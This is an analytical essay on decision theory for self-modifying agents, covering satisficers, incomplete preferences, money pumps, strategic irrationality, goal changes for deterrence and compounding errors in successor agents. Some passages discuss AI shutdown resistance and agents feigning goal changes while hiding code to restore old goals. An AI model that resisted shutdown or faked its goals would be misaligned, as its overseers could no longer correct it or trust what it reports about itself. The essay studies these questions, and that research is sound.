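A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. If its threshold is an expected utility of 5, it is indifferent between options with expected utilities of 6 and 9. In Armstrong's terms, it maximises a function of expected utility that is 0 below 5 and 1 from 5 upwards.

That function never decreases, so extra U can't lower the satisficer's score. Becoming a U-maximiser with an expected U of 9 would give it a score of 1, the same as staying a satisficer with an expected U of 6, so the change is permitted but not required. A maximiser, however, has a reason not to become a satisficer, because it might then settle for 6 when it could have 9.

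This asymmetry could matter over a long time. A satisficer that redesigns itself for other reasons, and picks arbitrarily among the acceptable designs, may eventually become a maximiser. The maximiser would have no reason to change back. Satisficers could therefore become rarer even though none had an incentive to convert. A satisficer may also have to convert if its threshold is hard to reach. If it expects only 4.5 by staying as it is and 9 by becoming a maximiser, only converting is good enough.

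One of Armstrong's commenters would define a satisficer differently, as an agent that applies the threshold to each outcome before averaging, and so maximises its probability of getting at least 5. This agent is already an expected-utility maximiser, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It has a reason to gather more resources even if they only raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.999%. Whether a satisficer has "enough" therefore depends on whether it stops at a good expectation or keeps trying to make a good outcome more certain.

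### Options that an agent can't compare

Armstrong and his colleagues accept that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, at least in theory. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees in *There are no coherence theorems*, using agents with incomplete preferences as counterexamples. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

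Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Call the egg A, the egg plus a dollar A+, and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it gets an extra dollar, whereas adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make this agent prefer it to the album. As with the two friends' pizza toppings, no utility function can describe these preferences.

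Such an agent seems easy to exploit. It starts with A+ and swaps it for B, which it doesn't think is worse. Then it swaps B for A, which it doesn't think is worse either. It now has the egg without the dollar.

Thornley blocks this with a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took the album. It won't accept A, which is worse than A+, so it keeps the album. The rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, since it never preferred A to the album.

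The rule does not force an agent to act against its preferences in other cases, provided the agent knows which options are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent gives up X to choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The agent must then take Z, which goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then Y and Z are both worse than X, so the agent would have kept X.

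The rule needed one correction. An agent might turn down the egg for a raffle ticket that it prefers, and then win nothing. If someone then offers it the egg for a dollar, the original rule would make it refuse, because the egg less a dollar is worse than the egg it turned down. Thornley agreed that this would be silly, and limited the rule to cases in which the agent hasn't resolved any uncertainty since it turned the option down.

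Thornley also went through the theorems that people usually cite to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem is too, but it assumes complete preferences from the start. Thornley thinks Omohundro's 2007 proof failed because it overlooked completeness.

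Some commenters objected to Thornley's title because all these theorems exist and are relevant to coherence, but that is mostly a dispute about a name. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument from exploitation in his paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* According to Riley Harris's summary, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict what an expected-utility maximiser would do.

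### Should past offers matter?

Gustafsson has the most direct reply to Thornley's rule. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he argues that a rational choice should depend only on the options still open. Two agents could both hold the album and be offered the egg, where one used to own the egg and a dollar and the other has always had the album. Thornley's rule requires the first to refuse but allows the second to accept, although they have the same options and preferences. Gustafsson thinks the option the first agent gave up is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what it does now.

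If he is right, an agent with incomplete preferences can be forced to pay for nothing. Suppose it owns the egg and knows that a seller will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

The agent reasons backwards and ignores what it has already refused. It might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the album less a dollar, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept. At the second offer, it might pay two dollars or wait for the album. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it two dollars, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg less one dollar, so it pays one dollar. It could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four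 offers.

Under Thornley's rule, the agent can safely turn down the first offer here too. If it has refused to pay one dollar, it won't pay two, and if it has refused the album, it won't take the album less a dollar.

Thornley also points out that he and Gustafsson are asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks how advanced AI will behave. Anyone predicting that behaviour needs to show that the AI will ignore options it has turned down. There is little reason to expect this, since remembering them would protect it from losses. Thornley's point seems right for self-modification. If an agent can avoid every such loss by following the rule, a philosopher's objection to the rule doesn't give it a reason to change.

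A drawback of the rule, as another commenter noted, is that the agent has to remember what it has turned down, while an agent with complete preferences doesn't. After thousands of trades, it might take less effort to rank the egg and the album once and for all. But ranking things also takes work. Gustafsson replies that an agent doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair of options, just as a calculator doesn't store the answer to every sum. It only needs a method for ranking them when the choice comes up. So either approach could take less effort, depending on how hard the comparisons are and how many past offers the agent has to remember.

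### When the agent doesn't know what it will be offered

The two friends bargaining over pizza toppings missed a gain because neither would allow a swap he disliked. Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that a single agent can look ahead. Under his extended rule, Caprice, an agent doesn't make a series of trades if another available series leads to something it prefers, and otherwise it chooses however it likes. If the agent has A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+, it won't just keep A, because it prefers A+ to A.

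Wentworth answers that agents seldom know which trades are coming. Suppose the agent has the egg and can swap it for the album. If it swaps, there is a 50% chance that someone will then offer it A+ for the album, an offer it plans to accept. Thornley treats the first swap as a lottery with an equal chance of A+ and the album. The agent may have no preference between this lottery and the egg, in which case neither swapping nor keeping the egg is a mistake.

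A commenter found this hard to accept. If the agent swaps, it ends up with something better than the egg or something it can't compare with the egg, and never with anything worse. Surely it should swap? Thornley replied that this principle leads in a circle. An agent that followed it would have to prefer:

- the album to a coin toss between the album less a dollar and the egg plus a dollar;
- that coin toss to the egg;
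- the egg to a coin toss between the egg less a dollar and the album plus a dollar;
- that second coin toss to the album.

In each comparison, the first option is better if the coin lands one way, and the agent can't compare the two outcomes if it lands the other way. So the principle would replace a gap in the agent's preferences with a cycle, which is hardly better.

Rationality may still constrain an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent can't compare the boxes' contents. But each box has the same chances of containing the egg or the album, and the left one also has an extra dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires the agent to prefer the left box in cases like this. If so,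 an agent that violated this requirement could have a reason to repair itself, and the repair wouldn't involve ranking the egg against the album.

### Would the gaps last?

Some of Thornley's critics think that incomplete preferences would make little difference in the end, because an agent that remembers its choices and acts consistently with them will behave more and more as if its preferences were complete. Thornley grants that this could happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but it might take a very long time. For example, an agent that has chosen the egg over the album must then refuse to swap the egg for the album less a dollar, but it may still have no preference between the egg and the album plus a dollar.

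Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* puts limits on this process for agents that follow a similar rule. If no new options appear, the agent's preferences don't become any more complete in practice. If new options do appear, the number of options the agent can't compare sets a permanent limit on how far the process can go. Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare hay with water and arbitrarily sets off towards the hay. We can now predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay. A commenter on the paper thinks this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent settles everything when it chooses its first plan. That plan does settle what the agent will do, but this doesn't show that the agent had a reason to choose it over the others.

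An advanced agent might also think harder and decide which option it values more. One commenter expects this because computation takes few resources and the important choices will have high stakes. More thought would close a gap that came from ignorance, for example if the agent hadn't checked whether the egg was genuine, but it might not close one that remained once the agent knew all the facts. People can know a good deal about two careers and still be unable to rank them, even when one comes with a slightly higher salary.

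Thornley admits a more serious weakness. An agent with a gap in its preferences may have no reason to fill the gap, but it may also have no reason to keep it. If the agent came to prefer the egg to the album, it would start choosing the egg, which it already regarded as an acceptable choice. So it might be indifferent to completing its preferences, much as a satisficer can be indifferent to becoming a maximiser. Thornley was considering whether designers could train an agent to want to keep its preferences as they are, but he wouldn't want to rely on this.

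Thornley cares about this because he hopes incomplete preferences could make AI systems easier to shut down. An AI with no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time might not try to prevent its own shutdown, even if one option became slightly better. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce how well models perform. If this is true of Thornley's solution, developers would have a reason to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences even if the agent had none.

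## When giving away resources or becoming less rational pays

An agent with gaps in its preferences departs from expected-utility maximisation. But even an agent that has no such gaps and always chooses by expected utility may have a reason to give up some of what it owns or to make itself less rational.

### Why extra resources can't hurt a lone agent

More resources can't harm a rational agent that is alone and can leave things unused. Suppose it has 10 units of fuel, and its best plan for them has an expected utility of V(10). With 11 units, it could follow the same plan and leave one unit in the tank, so

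V(11) ≥ V(10).

Each addition of space to a computer program also usually helps less than the last, as Omohundro noted in his 2007 Stanford talk. The program can use the space to store answers instead of recomputing them, and at the extreme it could be one enormous table of answers.

Ignoring a resource can cause a loss. Power companies, for example, sometimes pay customers to take electricity because shutting down a large plant would cost more. Even when an agent can ignore a resource without loss, owning it may affect how others behave, what the agent's goods are worth, or what the agent itself does later.

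### Giving up units to avoid an attack

Suppose an agent has 10 units of a resource, and a neighbour will attack and take 6 of them if the agent holds 8 or more. The agent ends up with 4 units if it keeps everything, but 7 if it gives away 3 first. Leaving 3 units unused wouldn't help, because the neighbour responds to how much the agent owns, regardless of how much it uses.

The agent could just as well burn the 3 units, as long as the neighbour knows they are gone. If it could hide them, it would keep all 10. If an agent that keeps everything is attacked with probability p, it can expect to end up with 10 − 6p units, so giving away 3 is worthwhile only if p is more than a half.

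### Throwing goods away to raise their price

Aumann and Peleg (1974) pointed out in *A note on Gale's example* that an agent can gain from losing goods even when nobody threatens it. In their example, one trader owns 20 units of a good x and another owns 10 units of a good y. After trading, the first has 4 of x and 2 of y. If the first trader throws away half of its x before trading, it ends up with more of both goods, 5 of each.

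A smaller example shows how this works. Suppose each trader's utility is

u = 1/(1/x + 1/y),

so that a lot of one good is worth little without some of the other. The first trader owns 4 of x and the second owns 1 of y. Both take the market price as given.

With this utility function, a little extra x is worth (y/x)² times as much to a trader as the same amount of extra y. Each trader therefore buys and sells until this figure equals the price. Both face the same price, so both end up holding the two goods in the same proportion as the market as a whole. The price of x, measured in units of y, must then be

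(total y ÷ total x)².

With 4 units of x and 1 unit of y in the market, the price of x is 1/16 of a unit of y. The first trader's 4 units of x are worth a quarter of a unit of y, while the second trader has a whole unit of y. The first trader therefore has a fifth of the total wealth and gets a fifth of each good. If it destroys 3 of its 4 units, the price of x rises to 1, so it has half of the total wealth and gets half of each good.

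| What the first trader does | Price of x | What it ends up with | Its utility | The second trader's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 4 of x | 1/16 | 0.8 of x, 0.2 of y | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Destroys 3 of x | 1 | 0.5 of x, 0.5 of y | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives 3 of x to the second trader | 1/16 | 0.2 of x, 0.05 of y | 0.04 | 0.76 |

Giving the 3 units to the second trader doesn't help, because they stay in the market. The total amounts don't change, so the price doesn't either, and the first trader becomes poorer.

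Destroying x helps the first trader here because the price of x rises faster than the quantity falls. The trader has a quarter as much x, but each unit is worth 16 times as much. Destroying x might not help if the traders could more easily substitute one good for the other. With a utility of √(xy), for example, the price would only quadruple. The first trader would have half of the total wealth either way, and destroying 3 units would cut its utility from 1 to 0.5.

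The first trader gains at the second trader's expense, because the original market outcome was already one where neither could do better without the other doing worse. Oil producers use the same effect when they agree to hold back some of their output.

Holding goods back is better than destroying them if the trader can manage it. If it sold half a unit of x at a price of 1 and kept the other 3.5, its utility would be about 0.44. But after that sale, both traders would gain from trading again at a lower price, and if the second trader foresees this, it will wait for the lower price. Destroying the goods rules out the later sale, which the first trader can't trust its later self to refuse, even though that later self will be perfectly rational.

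### Locking resources away from a later self

An agent has more reason to distrust its later self if it expects to make bad choices. Suppose it has 100 units and thinks there is a 60% chance that it will later waste 80 of them. If it keeps everything, it can expect to get the benefit of

100 − 0.6 × 80 = 52 units.

Someone offers to lock the money up safely in exchange for 30 units. The agent should accept, because it would have 70 left and be sure of using them well. It should be willing to give up as many as 48. Some savers make a similar choice when they agree to a penalty for withdrawing their money early.

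An agent that can edit itself may have a better option. If spending 10 units were certain to remove its wasteful habit, the agent would have 90 left. But if the repair works only half the time, the agent can expect to have 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (90 − 48) = 66 units, and would do better to spend units on the lock instead.

The later self may not think it is wasting anything. If its tastes have changed, it will probably see the lock as a nuisance and the 30 units as thrown away. The agent still locks up the money because it judges the decision by its present utilities.

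### What counts as a loss

The abstract of Omohundro's 2007 paper lists resource acquisition as one of four drives that self-improvement produces, along with efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. It doesn't mention any reason to give resources away. Smith's (2008) summary of the paper's mathematical appendix, in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, doesn't discuss losses that benefit the agent either.

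As Smith puts the main theorem, an agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser can lose unlimited resources without compensation from whoever takes them, while a maximiser can't. The case of the threatening neighbour is a problem for this wording, because if the threat returned every year, a maximiser might give away 3 units each year and get nothing back from the recipients.

Omohundro's own definition of exploitation avoids this problem because it counts only losses that bring the agent nothing it values. The agent that gives away 3 units avoids losing 6, the trader gets a better price, and the agent that pays for a lock expects to save more than it spends, so none of them is a counterexample to his theorem.

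These cases show that the amount an agent loses is a poor measure of its irrationality. Someone who saw the agent give away 3 units without knowing about the neighbour would probably think it was faulty. A program that searched its own code for wasteful habits could make the same mistake and delete the habit that was keeping it safe.

None of these losses makes an agent less rational. The agent that gives away 3 units keeps the same beliefs, goals and way of choosing. To test whether self-modification makes an agent steadily more rational, we need cases in which the agent gives up some of its rationality.

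### A drug that makes a man irrational

The best-known case comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit describes a version in which a robber tells a man to unlock his safe and threatens to start killing the man's children if he refuses. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but if the man gives in, the robber may still kill the whole family to avoid being caught.

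The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a while. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats no longer work on him. The man also won't be able to call the police, so the robber will have less reason to kill anyone.

Suppose the man values his family's lives at 1,000 units and the contents of the safe at 20. He thinks the robber is 30% likely to kill them all if he opens the safe, and 5% likely if he takes the drug. He also expects to do 50 units of damage while irrational. Opening the safe then has an expected loss of 20 + 300 = 320 units, and taking the drug has an expected loss of 50 + 50 = 100, so a rational man would take the drug.

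The drug protects him only if the robber knows that he has taken it. Pretending to be mad would be better still, if he were a good enough actor, because he would get the same protection without the damage.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) agree with Omohundro that almost any somewhat irrational AI system would make more progress towards its goals by becoming rational. They make exceptions for a system that others would treat worse if they knew it was rational, and for a system whose goals include being irrational.

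### Adding a taste for revenge

An agent might also protect itself by changing what it wants. Omohundro expected AI systems to protect their utility functions, but he gave three exceptions in his 2008 lecture. All three arise because a system has to store its utility function physically.

A system may have reason to change its stored utility function if its goal refers to that function. For example, if it wants the stored function to have the value zero for as long as possible, it should overwrite the function. A system whose utility function takes up a lot of memory might also delete the parts it never expects to use. Omohundro thought people were unlikely to build systems like these.

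He found the remaining exception more interesting, and credited it to the researcher Carl Shulman. A system could give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then show potential attackers that it has made this change.

The agent with 10 units could use this against its neighbour. Suppose an attack would leave the agent with 4 units, and it could then use 2 of them to retaliate, making the neighbour lose 8. An agent that cares only about its units wouldn't do this, so the neighbour can safely attack and gain 6. But if the agent gives itself a desire for revenge that is worth more than 2 units to it, it will retaliate. Attacking would then leave the neighbour 8 − 6 = 2 units worse off, so it leaves the agent alone. The agent keeps all 10 units, which is better than giving away 3.

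The danger is that the neighbour may attack anyway. If there is a probability q of this, the agent can expect

10(1 − q) + 2q = 10 − 8q units.

The agent would do better to give away 3 units if q were more than 3/8. It also has to convince the neighbour that the desire is real, which Omohundro recognised could be difficult.

Miller and colleagues argue that changing its utility function can itself be part of an agent's best behaviour, as judged by its present utility function. An agent that would benefit from vengeful behaviour might therefore need to change its goals rather than just act vengefully. In their example, a villain threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you adopt different goals, and he has a scanner that reads minds, so pretending to have changed won't satisfy him.

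They conclude that an agent will usually change its utility function only if it cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe the change. It must also expect to do better, as judged by its old utility function. An agent that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would therefore have much less reason to change its goals than one surrounded by rivals.

### Changing goals to influence others

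The same reasoning applies to promises. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system that wants Alice to be nice to it and offers her a reward for doing so. Suppose the system gains 10 units if she is nice and loses 3 by giving the reward. Once she has been nice, it has no reason to give the reward. Alice realises this, so she is mean. If the system visibly gave itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, it could gain a net 7 units.

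A reputation for keeping promises might have the same effect, but an agent that can edit itself has a weaker reason to protect its reputation. If it cheated Alice, it could then win back other people's trust by giving itself the dislike of breaking promises.

A self-modifying agent wouldn't necessarily want to make itself completely honest. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle's strength will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, in which case the defender loses 100 units. An attacker who doesn't know will only raid the surrounding fields, and the defender loses 20.

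If everyone knows that the defender can't lie, it announces that the castle is strong whenever that is true. Its silence therefore reveals that the castle is weak, and it loses an average of 50 units. If everyone knows that it can lie, nobody learns anything from what it says, and it loses only 20.

Changes that help one agent can also make everyone poorer. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them would hate to receive less than $80, it will probably get $80, because the other would rather have $20 than nothing. If both have this preference, they get nothing.

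Suppose a proportion s of the agents have already made the change. An agent that makes it can expect 80(1 − s) dollars from a partner chosen at random. One that doesn't can expect 50(1 − s) + 20s dollars, if unchanged agents split the money equally with each other. The change is worthwhile until s reaches 60%, and by then every agent can expect only $32, instead of the $50 each would have got if none had changed.

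An agent might even benefit from its enemies' attempts to harm it. In another example, a system whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips prepares to meet hostile agents by visibly changing its goals so that green paperclips would cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

A series of changes can also be disastrous by the agent's original standard, even if the agent chooses each one well. Suppose the paperclip maximiser expects to make 100 paperclips alone. It allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally. Together they expect to make 120 of each, so both gain by their original standards.

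They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and will go to war unless they adopt its goals. War would leave them with 40 thumbtacks and 40 paperclips, while joining would produce 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. They value each item at half a unit, so war is worth 40 and joining is worth 100, and they join. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it expected each change to be an improvement by the goals it had at the time.

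Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could have protected itself by adding a condition to its first change that ruled out any later change that was worse by its original goal. It would then have chosen the war and the 40 paperclips. But partners would be wary of any provision that made its new liking for thumbtacks easy to erase. They would also look for hidden code that could later restore its old goals, because pretending to change often benefits an agent more than really changing.

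### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to become vengeful, trustworthy or even mad, it is also rational to do what a vengeful, trustworthy or mad person does. He was mainly concerned with promises that would be worse for us to keep. Other people won't make agreements with us if they expect us to break our word, and Gauthier thought most of us are too easy to read to hide that intention. So it is in our interests to be trustworthy. He concluded that it is rational to keep our promises even when we know that breaking one would benefit us.

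Parfit accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like this, but denies that acting on it must then be rational. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

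Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed it would make our lives go better. He accepted the implication that the threatened man should keep the coconut and die, but later required that we still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition was good for us.

Parfit changes the story to fit the new rule. Suppose the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't learned to ignore threats. He still has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition was good for him, so the rule still tells him to keep the coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so the man will soon be free if he hands the coconut over. It is very hard to believe that he should keep it and die because ignoring threats once saved his life.

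Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only as long as having it makes our lives go better. This gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but Parfit argues that it undermines the defence of promises. Being trustworthy helps us when we make an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, we might be able to break it quickly and secretly. We would then be better off if we stopped being trustworthy just long enough to do so.

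Gauthier said that the drugged man's crazy acts were rational because they convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit replied that the robber might have watched him take the drug and known what it does. In that case, when the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, the fire has no good effects. Gauthier's view still implies that burning them is rational, because the act comes from a disposition that is useful to have.

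Gauthier also argued that we should accept his view because doing so would be better for us. An early version of this argument assumed the standard theory that a rational act is one that we can expect to be best for us. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that if this theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, its implication that we should believe Gauthier's view is no evidence for that view. Gauthier later dropped this assumption, but Parfit points out that a belief can be useful without being true.

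Parfit seems to be right. The standard theory already implies that the man should take the drug, so we don't have to call his later acts rational to explain why he should. Parfit concludes that an agent that can change itself can't always do what is rational by the standard theory, because refusing to acquire a useful disposition would be irrational, and acquiring it would make some of the agent's later acts irrational.

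### Making revenge rational

Agents that can change their preferences may be able to avoid this problem. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, considers a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible. It can prevent an attack only if it would really retaliate, but once an attack had happened, retaliation would only kill more people.

Gauthier would say that retaliating is rational because it was rational to form the intention to retaliate. The philosopher Mark Vorobej argued instead that forming the intention can't be rational because retaliating would be irrational. MacIntosh proposes that the country should change its preferences before any attack, so that it values retaliation for its own sake. Making this change is rational by the country's old preferences, and if an attack then comes, retaliating is the best action by its new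 ones.

MacIntosh rejects the objection that the desire for revenge was only a means of preventing harm, and so the country should drop it once deterrence has failed, arguing that the reason for acquiring a preference can differ from its content. The country acquired the desire to reduce harm, but it now wants to retaliate. After an attack, it no longer has the preference that would give it a reason to stop.

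He also suggests a more careful preference for retaliating only against attackers who could have been deterred. If the agent with 10 units could tell whether its neighbour belonged to the fraction q that would attack whatever it did, it wouldn't waste 2 units on revenge against such a neighbour. It could then expect 10 − 6q units instead of 10 − 8q.

MacIntosh's answer works well for Shulman's vengeful system. That system still has coherent beliefs and still chooses by expected utility, so by this standard it is as rational as before. Its revenge is a waste by its old goals, but it no longer has those goals. The systems that changed their goals to win Alice's trust, get $80 or join an alliance are also as rational as before, though some of them end up with very little of what they originally wanted.

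The drugged man, by contrast, burns his manuscripts while still wanting to preserve them. He is less rational while the drug lasts, yet his choice to take it maximised expected utility. This refutes the claim that self-modification makes an agent steadily more rational, even for an agent that starts out fully rational. Someone could rescue the claim by adopting Gauthier's view and calling the man's acts rational, but then almost any behaviour could count as rational if the disposition behind it was useful enough.

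A program with precise control over its own code could often avoid going mad. In the man's place, it could give itself an overriding desire never to give in to threats, and delete its memory of the robber's face so that it couldn't help the police. It would lose some knowledge, but it could still choose by expected utility.

This wouldn't help if someone demanded the irrationality itself. Suppose the villain with the scanner tells the program to adopt the fruit trader's circular preferences or lose everything it values. He wouldn't accept any change of goals that left the program coherent. If it couldn't fool the scanner or escape, it would maximise expected utility by adopting the circular preferences. It would also have a reason to arrange to remove them once the villain had gone, if it could do so without him noticing.

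## The view that self-modification can make an imperfect agent worse

A program that adopts circular preferences to satisfy a villain makes itself less rational deliberately. An agent can also become less rational by accident, even if it is almost perfect, by choosing a slightly flawed successor that goes on to choose a worse one. A perfect agent would not start this decline.

### Three ways to judge a change

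An agent judging a change to itself must decide which utility function to score the future with and which policy to expect itself to follow. Everitt and colleagues describe three kinds of agent. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts what its modified self would do. A hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy however it modifies itself.

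Suppose a chess program has 100 games left and wins 60% of them. It can edit itself in no time at all, and it counts one unit for each win. The three kinds of agent would score its options like this:

| Edit | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A better search routine | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| A utility function that always returns the maximum | 100 | 60 | 5 |
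| A damaged move chooser | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Only the realistic column gives the number of games the program would win. As Everitt and colleagues define it, the hedonistic agent also predicts its future moves from its present policy, so it predicts no harm from the damaged move chooser.

They prove that the edit with the hedonistic score of 100 is the best option for any hedonistic agent, whatever its original goal. An ignorant agent gives every modification the same value, so it might make any of them. It doesn't want to damage itself, but it has no reason to avoid doing so. They mention a Mars rover that damages its own computer by running into a rock, which an ignorant rover wouldn't expect to make its later choices any worse.

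The realistic agent is safe if its first policy is optimal. Suppose today's policy is optimal by the original utility function. If it selected a successor that would choose badly after some observation, its expected utility would be lower than if it had selected an optimal one, so it wouldn't be optimal. An optimal policy therefore selects only optimal successors, each of which does the same at the next step.

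This protects only the path the agent takes, so the chess program might forget how to continue an opening it never plays. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that its utilities and observations depend on its actions in the world and not on the modifications.

The proof depends on the agent being optimal, a standard no real agent meets. Because an optimal agent never gives up anything, the proof rules out a successor that loses even a millionth of a unit.

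### Small errors that grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to a self-modifying agent whose choices fall slightly short of optimal. It calls an agent an ε-optimiser if the expected utility of its choice is at most ε below that of the best available choice.

The agent earns between 0 and 1 unit at each step, and it discounts later units by a factor of γ per step. A unit at the next step counts for γ, a unit at the step after that for γ², and so on. The most it can expect is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 units if γ is 0.9 and 100 units if γ is 0.99.

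Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent tolerates a loss of 0.1 units. It can accept a successor that will lose 0.111 units from the next step onwards, because that loss, discounted to the present, is 0.9 × 0.111, or about 0.1. If that successor tolerates a loss of 0.111, it can accept one that will lose 0.123. The tolerated loss grows by a ninth with each successor, even though no agent exceeds its own tolerance.

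In general, a loss of δ at step t counts for γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. The first agent is an ε-optimiser, so this can't be more than ε, and δ can't be more than ε/γ^(t−1). Nor can the agent lose more than everything. Compared with going back to its original policy at step t, its expected loss is therefore at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Like Everitt and colleagues, Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on its modifications. The agent only has to be an ε-optimiser at the start.

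The table shows how fast this limit rises if the agent begins by tolerating a loss of 1% of the most it could earn:

| Steps since the start | Largest expected loss, γ = 0.9 | Largest expected loss, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 24% | 1.4% |
| 44 | 100% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 100% | 7.5% |
| 459 | 100% | 100% |

The more patient agent lasts about ten times as long, but the limit reaches 100% for both.

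Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to the limit. In terms of a lever that pays one unit per press, with γ at 0.9, the agent is a series of versions that each hand over to the next. The first 44 versions press the lever, and all the later ones leave it alone. Discounted to the start, the missing units are worth 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the first version is within its tolerance of 0.1. At step 45, the agent gives up all 10 discounted units it could still have had. An agent that was an ε-optimiser in every situation and couldn't modify itself would never be more than 0.1 units below the best.

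Tětek and colleagues accept that an agent which really cares less about later units has lost very little by its own standards. But designers may add a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they would see the loss at step 45 as a disaster. Even with the discount, the agent does not become steadily more rational. The 45th version makes the worst choice available by the utility function it inherited, so it is less rational than the first version, however little the first version cared about step 45.

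The limit applies to the average over everything the agent might observe, so a particular observation can lead to a much larger loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a warning light comes on at the first step. With the same γ and ε, the agent could adopt a successor that earns nothing from then on if the light comes on. That would lose 9 discounted units, but the expected loss is only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 units, so the agent could accept it.

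### Errors that stay the same size

Tětek and colleagues also consider three agents that choose perfectly but are each wrong about one thing: their utilities, their beliefs or their discount factor. Self-modification doesn't increase the most that any of them can lose. Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to each agent by its own mistaken standard, so its successors choose as well by that standard as the original would have.

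An error in the utility function does the least harm. If the agent's utilities are off by at most 0.01 at each step, it might overrate one option by 0.01, underrate another by 0.01, and choose the first even though it is 0.02 worse. It can lose up to 2% of the maximum utility it could get, whatever its discount factor.

Errors in beliefs can do much more damage than errors in choosing. Suppose an agent crosses one of two bridges every day and earns a unit a day until a bridge collapses under it. One bridge never collapses, and the other has a 2% chance of collapsing each day. The agent thinks both have a 1% chance, so it has no reason to avoid the bad one. If its discount factor γ is 0.99 and it always takes the bad bridge, it can expect only about a third of the 100 discounted units it would get from the safe one. If γ is 0.9, it loses only 17%, because it cares less about the distant days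 it probably won't reach. So patience slows the growth of errors in choosing but makes errors in beliefs more harmful.

Impatience can be just as bad. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. One plan earns one unit at each of the next seven steps and then nothing. Another earns nothing for seven steps and then one unit at every step. The agent values the plans at 5.2 and 4.8 units, so it chooses the first. With the right discount factor, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2 units.

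These agents can lose a great deal, but their judgement does not get worse over time. If an agent combines one of these errors with imperfect choice, the loss from imperfect choice can still grow exponentially.

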